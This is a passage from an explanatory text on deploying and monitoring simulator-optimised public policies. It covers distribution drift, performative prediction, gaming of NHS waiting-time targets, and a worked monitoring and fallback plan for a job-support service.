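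The team should register predictions about behaviour as well as the final score. In the investment game, comparing a forecast of the head player's payments in each round with the actual payments could have shown where the rational model was wrong before anyone voted. The team should also state in its plan how it will handle dropouts. Koster and colleagues excluded the roughly 10% of common-pool games in which someone dropped out, and such exclusions can make a policy look better than it is if the people it treats worst are the ones who leave.

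### What games and short trials cannot show

A trial in a game tests whether the simulator predicts how people play that game, but not whether the game resembles the society the policy is for. The common-pool simulator predicted people's play very well, but Koster and colleagues say their results offer no guarantee for more complex, natural settings. They also don't know whether the policy would work equally well outside Britain and the United States, where all their participants came from.

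The games also leave out most of what makes an institution hard to run. In the investment game, a program applied the rule perfectly and all the players could see what the others had paid in. A head player who disliked the rule could stop contributing, but could not hide coins, move abroad or campaign against it. Nobody had earned or inherited their coins, and people may object more strongly to sharing money they have worked for. The game ended within half an hour, so no one had to decide whether to train for a job or start a firm under a rule that might last for decades.

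Votes in a game measure a policy's popularity among people who have just played, and three tail players can always outvote one head player. Koster and colleagues acknowledge that their method could favour a majority at a minority's expense, and suggest adding protections for minorities to the objective. They reject "AI government" and propose the method for finding policies that elected representatives could consider.

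Field trials remove some of these limits. Taobao's shoppers were spending their own money, and the children playing Refraction could quit whenever they liked. But a small field trial leaves the surrounding system mostly as it was. If a few hundred people receive a wage subsidy, employers have little reason to change what they pay everyone else, though they might if the whole country received it.

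Randomising whole communities captures more of these effects. Mexico randomly assigned villages to its school subsidy, so families could respond to their neighbours' choices as well as to the money. But a trial with an announced end date is a temporary policy, and people may act sooner than they otherwise would, as Lucas's firms did in response to a temporary tax credit.

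## Monitoring and recalibrating after the policy is in use

A policy that did well in its trial can become less effective later. Prices, jobs or the weather change for reasons unrelated to the policy. People learn the rule and look for ways round it, and language models like the one in the SocioHack experiments could help them. The policy also determines what data the team can collect, so refitting the simulator to new data may not correct the simulator's most harmful error.

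### The shop that sells out

A shop orders ten sandwiches a day and sells all ten, so the owner knows only that customers wanted at least ten. If demand fell to six, the owner would notice four sandwiches left over, but if it rose to fifteen, the sales record would look the same.

Parikh and colleagues at Amazon ask what someone should do after adopting the policy that scored best in a simulator. The policy's owner has only on-policy data, meaning data on the outcomes of the actions the policy takes. The researchers assume that the simulator was exactly right when it was calibrated, but that some unrecorded condition, such as the mix of quiet and busy locations, then begins to drift. The drift is visible if on-policy data are enough to work out the new best action, and invisible otherwise.

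An invented example with vending machines shows the difference. The operator knows what each order earns at each level of demand, in pounds per machine per day, but not how many machines are at each level. Every machine currently gets the medium order. At first, 20% of machines have low demand, 60% moderate and 20% high. If demand falls, these shares become 60%, 20% and 20%, and if it rises, they become 20%, 20% and 60%.

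| Order | Low demand | Middling demand | High demand | Average at first | Average after a fall | Average after a rise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 3.5 | 3.5 | 3.5 | 3.5 | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Medium (in use) | 2 | 5 | 5 | 4.4 | 3.2 | 4.4 |
| Large | −1 | 4 | 8 | 3.8 | 1.8 | 5.4 |

After the fall in demand, the medium order earns an average of £3.20 instead of £4.40. This average is £5 minus £3 times the share of machines with low demand, so the operator can detect the drift and work out that the share is now 60%. The small order is then best, however the other 40% of machines divide between middling and high demand. After the rise in demand, the medium order still earns £4.40, because it sells out at both middling and high demand. The operator therefore can't tell from the record that the large order would now earn £1 more.

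Trying the large order on some machines would show how many have high demand, because its profit depends on that number. Parikh and colleagues prove more generally that the mix of conditions can be worked out from the record only if the results of the actions in use depend on those conditions in enough different ways.

### Four strategies

The operator can choose among four strategies. They differ in how much value, as estimated by the simulator, the operator is willing to lose by trying actions that the current policy doesn't recommend.

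- Keep the policy and never refit the simulator (a limit of zero).
- Refit passively, using only on-policy data (also zero).
- Explore everywhere, letting an algorithm try other actions on any machine at any time (no limit).
- Experiment on a sample, assigning other actions at random to some machines over a period fixed in advance (a set limit).

If nothing has changed since calibration, Parikh and colleagues prove that no strategy beats keeping the policy. Any experiment is then a pure cost.

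Keeping a policy during an invisible drift can lead to large losses. Suppose a larger order would earn a shop £10 a day less than its present one, but each day on the present order builds up unmet demand that makes the larger one worth £1 a day more. The two orders are equally good on day 10. Over 110 days, the best time to switch is day 60. The shop then earns an extra £50 a day and finishes £2,500 ahead of a shop that never switched. Over 210 days, the best time to switch is day 110, and the loss from never switching is £10,000. Doubling the time after day 10 quadruples the loss.

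Passive refitting doesn't help this shop, however often its owner does it, because a simulator that estimates each order size separately keeps its original estimate for any size the shop has never tried.

An experiment can add value when an invisible drift has left the passive refit stuck on a worse action, or when the drift is continuing and the refit lags behind it. In both cases, the gain grows with the number of machines that share the pattern the experiment reveals, since machines outside the sample benefit too. If the records already determine the best action, the experiment costs money without adding value.

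If a change affects only the results of untried actions, monitoring cannot detect it until someone tries one of them, because the records are the same with or without the change. Suppose a detection method may raise a false alarm at most 5% of the time and must catch a real change at least 80% of the time. When nothing has changed, its expected loss is then at least 75% of the loss from trying a worse action once. In practice results are noisy, so the method would need many tries. Limiting the acceptable loss therefore also limits the chance of detecting a change.

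What analysts can learn from the data depends on how the operator assigns the untried actions. An experiment assigns them by a lottery with fixed odds, so the average result for each action is a fair estimate for the sample. An exploring algorithm may try large orders more often at machines that have recently sold well, which makes large orders look better than they are. Analysts can correct this by reweighting the results, as in the computer-tutor study, but only if the algorithm recorded the probability of each action and none of those probabilities was zero.

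### The vending-machine results

Parikh and colleagues compared the strategies in a simulation of 999 vending machines in nine zones over 1,024 days. Each machine could receive one of six order sizes. In the scenarios below, mistakes were expensive because unsold stock spoiled quickly, and any shift was a rise in demand beyond what the machines stocked. The table gives each strategy's gain over keeping the policy. For the two kinds of shift, the gain is the median over five speeds of change.

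| Strategy | Demand shifts in two zones | Demand shifts in all nine zones | Nothing changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refit passively | +16% | +51% | +1% |
| Explore, favouring uncertain actions | −5% | +35% | −26% |
| Explore, by random draws | −42% | +50% | −95% |
| Experiment on a sample | +11% | +72% | −1% |

Passive refitting did well here because it was more sophisticated than the shop owner's method. It used the known earnings from each order at each level of demand and estimated only the mix, as in the vending example. When demand shifted in two zones, every mix consistent with the records led to the same orders, so an experiment would not have changed them.

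The experiment's large lead in the third column depends on the speed of the shift. The lead was 21 points when half of the shift took about 23 days, 10 points when half took about 70 days, and at most 5 points at the other three speeds. In a smaller fleet of 27 machines, it was 25 points for a single lasting shift, 2 points when demand reversed every 256 days, and zero when demand reversed every 128 days. At that rate, the operator was spending resources on findings that soon went out of date.

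An experiment is also pointless when mistakes do little harm. When unsold stock stayed saleable for four more days, the original policy already stocked the machines almost to capacity, and no strategy beat it by more than about 4%.

The simulator was better at estimating how much value the tests would lose than at choosing which tests to run. Where nothing had changed, the tests lost about 2% of the policy's value compared with passive refitting, and the simulator had predicted 1.4% to 1.8%. But when all nine zones shifted, tests drawn at random from the same list did as well as those the simulator ranked highest.

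These results come from one simulated business, and the passive refit had unusually good information. A ministry rarely knows how each group of citizens responds to each action. The theory also assumes that one machine's stock doesn't affect another's sales and that the way orders turn into profit stays fixed. The second assumption fails when people learn to game a rule.

### When the policy causes the drift

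A bank that predicts a high risk of default charges a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) analyses cases like this, in which a model changes the data later used to refit it. The Lucas critique is a warning about the first forecast under a new policy, whereas this paper examines the effects of many rounds of refitting.

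A policy is performatively stable if it is the best choice given the behaviour it brings about, so refitting would return the same policy. A policy is performatively optimal if no other policy would score higher when each is scored on the behaviour it brings about. A stable policy need not be optimal, because refitting compares all the alternatives using the behaviour the current policy produced.

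Perdomo and colleagues prove that repeated refitting converges to a single stable policy if

ε < γ / β

Here ε measures how much people's behaviour changes per unit change in the policy, β measures how strongly a change in behaviour affects the benefit of adjusting the policy, and γ measures how sharply the score falls on either side of its best point. Each refit shrinks the distance to the stable policy to at most εβ/γ of its previous value. If people respond too strongly, refitting can cycle without settling. In one example, the outcome is 1 whenever the prediction is below one half and 0 otherwise, so the refitted prediction alternates between 0 and 1 indefinitely.

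Convergence can lead to a bad place. Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic (2021), in *Outside the Echo Chamber*, give a one-variable example that works as follows for a bus service. A town can run up to θ = 10 extra buses an hour. Each brings a benefit of z, and the cost is θ²/2:

score = θz − θ²/2

As people get used to the service and sell their cars, z settles at 0.75θ. The planner doesn't know this and treats the latest measured z as fixed, so θ = z looks best.

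| Round | Extra buses | Benefit per bus after people adjust | Real score | Score the refit predicts for its next choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 6 | 16 | 18 |
| 2 | 6 | 4.5 | 9 | 10.1 |
| 3 | 4.5 | 3.4 | 5.1 | 5.7 |
| Limit | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Each refitted model predicts an improvement, but the score falls each time. The process meets the condition for convergence, since ε is 0.75 and both β and γ are 1. It converges to no extra buses, which is stable because nobody waits for extra buses when none run. This is also the worst possible policy, and ten extra buses would score 10 × 7.5 − 50 = 25.

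Perdomo and colleagues show that stable and optimal policies are close together when people respond weakly enough. In the bus example, their bound on the distance is 15 buses, which is more than the whole range, so it doesn't show that the two policies are close.

One remedy is to model the response before optimising, as Miller and colleagues propose. The planner has already seen eight buses lead to a benefit of 6 and six buses to 4.5, so a straight line through the two points gives z = 0.75θ and shows that more buses are better. This works only if the planner has kept the first round's data and the response is linear. Khorsandi, Gupta and Mofakhami (2024), in *Tight Lower Bounds and Improved Convergence in Performative Prediction*, also use data from earlier rounds. Their method converges in more cases than refitting on the latest data alone, but it is still designed to find a stable solution,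 which here would mean no extra buses.

The reinforcement-learning version, which Mandal, Triantafyllou and Radanovic (2022) introduced in *Performative Reinforcement Learning*, lets the policy change both the rewards and the probabilities of what happens next. They prove that repeated optimisation converges if the score includes a large enough penalty on concentrating on a few situations and actions. The penalty needed for this guarantee grows steeply as future rewards get more weight. Raising the discount factor from 0.9 to 0.99 multiplies it by 10,000, and a penalty that large would probably outweigh the original objective. According to *Achieve Performatively Optimal Policy for Performative Reinforcement Learning* (2025), all earlier work in this area sought stable policies rather than optimal ones, and the paper looks for a method that reaches the optimal policy. *Local and Global Stability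 in Performative Reinforcement Learning* (2026) drops the assumption that the environment responds smoothly and studies mixtures of policies instead. That assumption often fails for people, because many of their choices are all-or-nothing, such as whether a household sells its second car.

### Waiting-time targets in the English health service

People who know they are being measured can also change the measurements. The best-documented case, which did not involve a simulator, is the annual star rating that the government gave each National Health Service organization in England from 2001. The government based the ratings mainly on a few key targets and published them, and managers of poor performers risked losing their jobs. *What's Measured Is What Matters* (Bevan and Hood, 2006) examined the results.

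Reported performance improved greatly. In 2002, 23% of patients in accident and emergency departments spent more than four hours there. By the spring of 2004 only 5.3% did, although more people were using the departments. By March 2003 almost nobody in England was waiting over a year for planned hospital admission, compared with 10% of those on waiting lists in Scotland, 16% in Wales and 22% in Northern Ireland, none of which had star ratings.

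From 1996, English ambulance services were supposed to reach 75% of life-threatening emergencies within eight minutes, but in 1999–2000 some managed only 40%. After the target became central to star ratings in 2002–03, the worst service reached nearly 70%. The other UK countries had the same target, but only England built it into a ranking, as Bevan and Hamblin (2009) point out in *Hitting and missing targets by ambulance services for emergency calls*.

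Some of the improvement was false. Bevan and Hood draw on several investigations that found gaming in different places, each by a different method.

- Inspectors plotted ambulance response times. In an honest record the number of calls tails off unevenly as times get longer, but some services had a spike at eight minutes and few calls just after it. A third of services had "corrected" their times.
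- Surveys asked patients how long they had waited in emergency departments. In 2004–05 the official share seen within four hours was 96%, but only 77% of patients reported this.
- Auditors made spot checks of waiting lists at 41 organizations. They found reporting errors at 19 and evidence of deliberate misreporting at three.
- Staff at one hospital filled in incident forms about harm to patients. The hospital had met its target for new eye appointments by cancelling and delaying follow-up appointments, which the target didn't cover. At least 25 patients lost their sight over two years.

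Other tactics involved real actions. Hospitals brought in extra staff and cancelled operations during the weeks when officials measured waiting times. Some kept patients in ambulances outside until staff were confident of seeing them within four hours of entering, and those ambulances could not answer other calls.

Bevan and Hood conclude that nobody knows how much of the improvement was genuine. The patient surveys suggest that some of it was, since the share reporting a wait of under four hours rose from 69% to 77% in two years. The journalist Nicholas Timmins, quoted by the LSE (London School of Economics), was certain that the regime worked and wrote that waiting times "duly fell, sharply and steadily". He may be right about the waits that had targets, but the patients who lost their sight were waiting for appointments outside the targets.

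A simulator refitted to the ambulance services' records would have overestimated how much pressure on managers speeds up ambulances. An optimiser using that simulator would then recommend more pressure, which would probably make the next set of records less accurate.

Much of the gaming came to light by chance, because no one systematically audited the data. Bevan and Hood call this an "audit hole" and note that ministers had little reason to fill it, since they benefited from good figures. They recommend independent audits, in-person visits, and some randomness in what inspectors check and when. They also warn that a statistical alarm works best on people who don't know about it. A method tested on old records would have identified Harold Shipman, a family doctor who murdered at least 215 patients, as early as 1988. But Shipman seemed able to stop killing when he thought he was under suspicion,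 so he would probably have kept deaths below a published threshold.

### An operating plan

The team should write the monitoring plan before the policy starts, when nobody has results to defend. Suppose a job-support service takes on 10,000 new claimants a month, a learned policy chooses what help each one gets, and 20% of them find work within three months.

#### Measures to watch

The team should keep watching the score and the measures it held back from the optimiser. It also needs at least one other measure of what the score tracks, taken from a source the staff don't control. For the job service, these could be the number of recorded placements, tax records showing who is in work, and the number of people who stop claiming without finding a job. The team should look at the whole distribution of each measure, since the ambulance spike didn't show up in the averages. It should also make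 some spot checks at random times and places, and can publish how it chooses them without publishing the dates.

#### A small randomised share

Each month a lottery exempts 4% of new claimants, or 400 people, from the learned policy. Half are assigned help under the service's old rule, so the team can check whether the learned policy still works better. The other half get forms of help that the learned policy rarely chooses for people like them, which is the only way to detect drift that doesn't show up in outcomes under that policy. The lottery should exclude any option the team already knows is harmful.

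If these alternatives are 2 percentage points worse on average, the lottery results in about eight fewer people finding work each month, or 96 a year. With 400 people a month, the service can reliably detect a difference of about 6 points between the policy and the alternatives taken together after one month, and about 1.7 points after a year. Comparing the policy with the old rule alone takes twice as long for the same precision. A service that expects faster changes needs to include a larger share of claimants in the lottery, and one whose mistakes do little harm may not need a lottery. Where claimants compete for the same jobs, the lottery should assign whole towns rather than individuals.

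The group on the old rule also helps show why results have worsened. If both groups do worse, the local economy has probably changed. If only the claimants under the learned policy do worse, the policy is the more likely cause. *Identifying Predictions That Influence the Future* (2024) addresses the same problem in data streams, looking for drift caused by a model's own predictions.

#### Triggers for refitting

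| What the team sees | Likely cause | First response |
|---|---|---|
| Results outside the simulator's 95% range for two months running | Visible drift | Refit, and test the new version on months kept out of the refit |
| People given other help do better than those under the policy | Invisible drift, or a policy that was never the best | Repeat with a larger sample, then change the policy |
| Recorded placements rise but tax records don't | Gaming | Send inspectors, and keep the disputed records out of the refit |
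| A refit predicts a gain and results get worse | The policy is changing people's behaviour | Stop refitting on the latest data, and compare results across all past policies |
| Harm to any group passes a limit set in advance | Any of these | Switch to the fallback policy, then investigate |

The first trigger requires two months in a row because one would cause too many false alarms. If results fall outside a 95% range by chance one month in twenty, a year of monthly checks has a 46% chance of at least one false alarm. Requiring two in a row lowers this to under 3%, as long as the months are independent, but delays the response to a real change by a month. That delay would be far too long in an epidemic, so the team would count days instead of months.

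The team should store with every record the version of the policy in force, the action taken and the probability with which the policy chose it. Without these, nobody can compare past policies or correct the averages. A refitted simulator needs the same validation as the first one, and a new policy that differs greatly from the old one needs a new trial. Publishing in advance the conditions for changing the policy makes people less likely to treat it as temporary.

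#### A fallback policy

The fallback should be a simple rule that staff can apply by hand if the software or the data fail. The old rule is a natural choice for the job service. The lottery keeps it in use, so staff remember how to run it and the team knows how well it works now. The team should practise switching over and list anything that a switch can't undo. For example, a town that cuts its buses can restore them within weeks, but passengers who have bought cars will take longer to return.

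#### Who can stop it

One named person should have the authority to suspend the policy at once, without having to prove what went wrong. That person's pay and reputation should not depend on the policy's score, and neither should the auditors'. At the University of Illinois, the chancellor had the authority to tighten the rules and used it within days of seeing cases rise. Frontline staff and claimants need a direct way to reach whoever can suspend the policy, because the cases of patients losing their sight came to light through incident forms, not through any target. If the official keeps the policy running after a trigger, they should record the reason and the date by which they will review it again.
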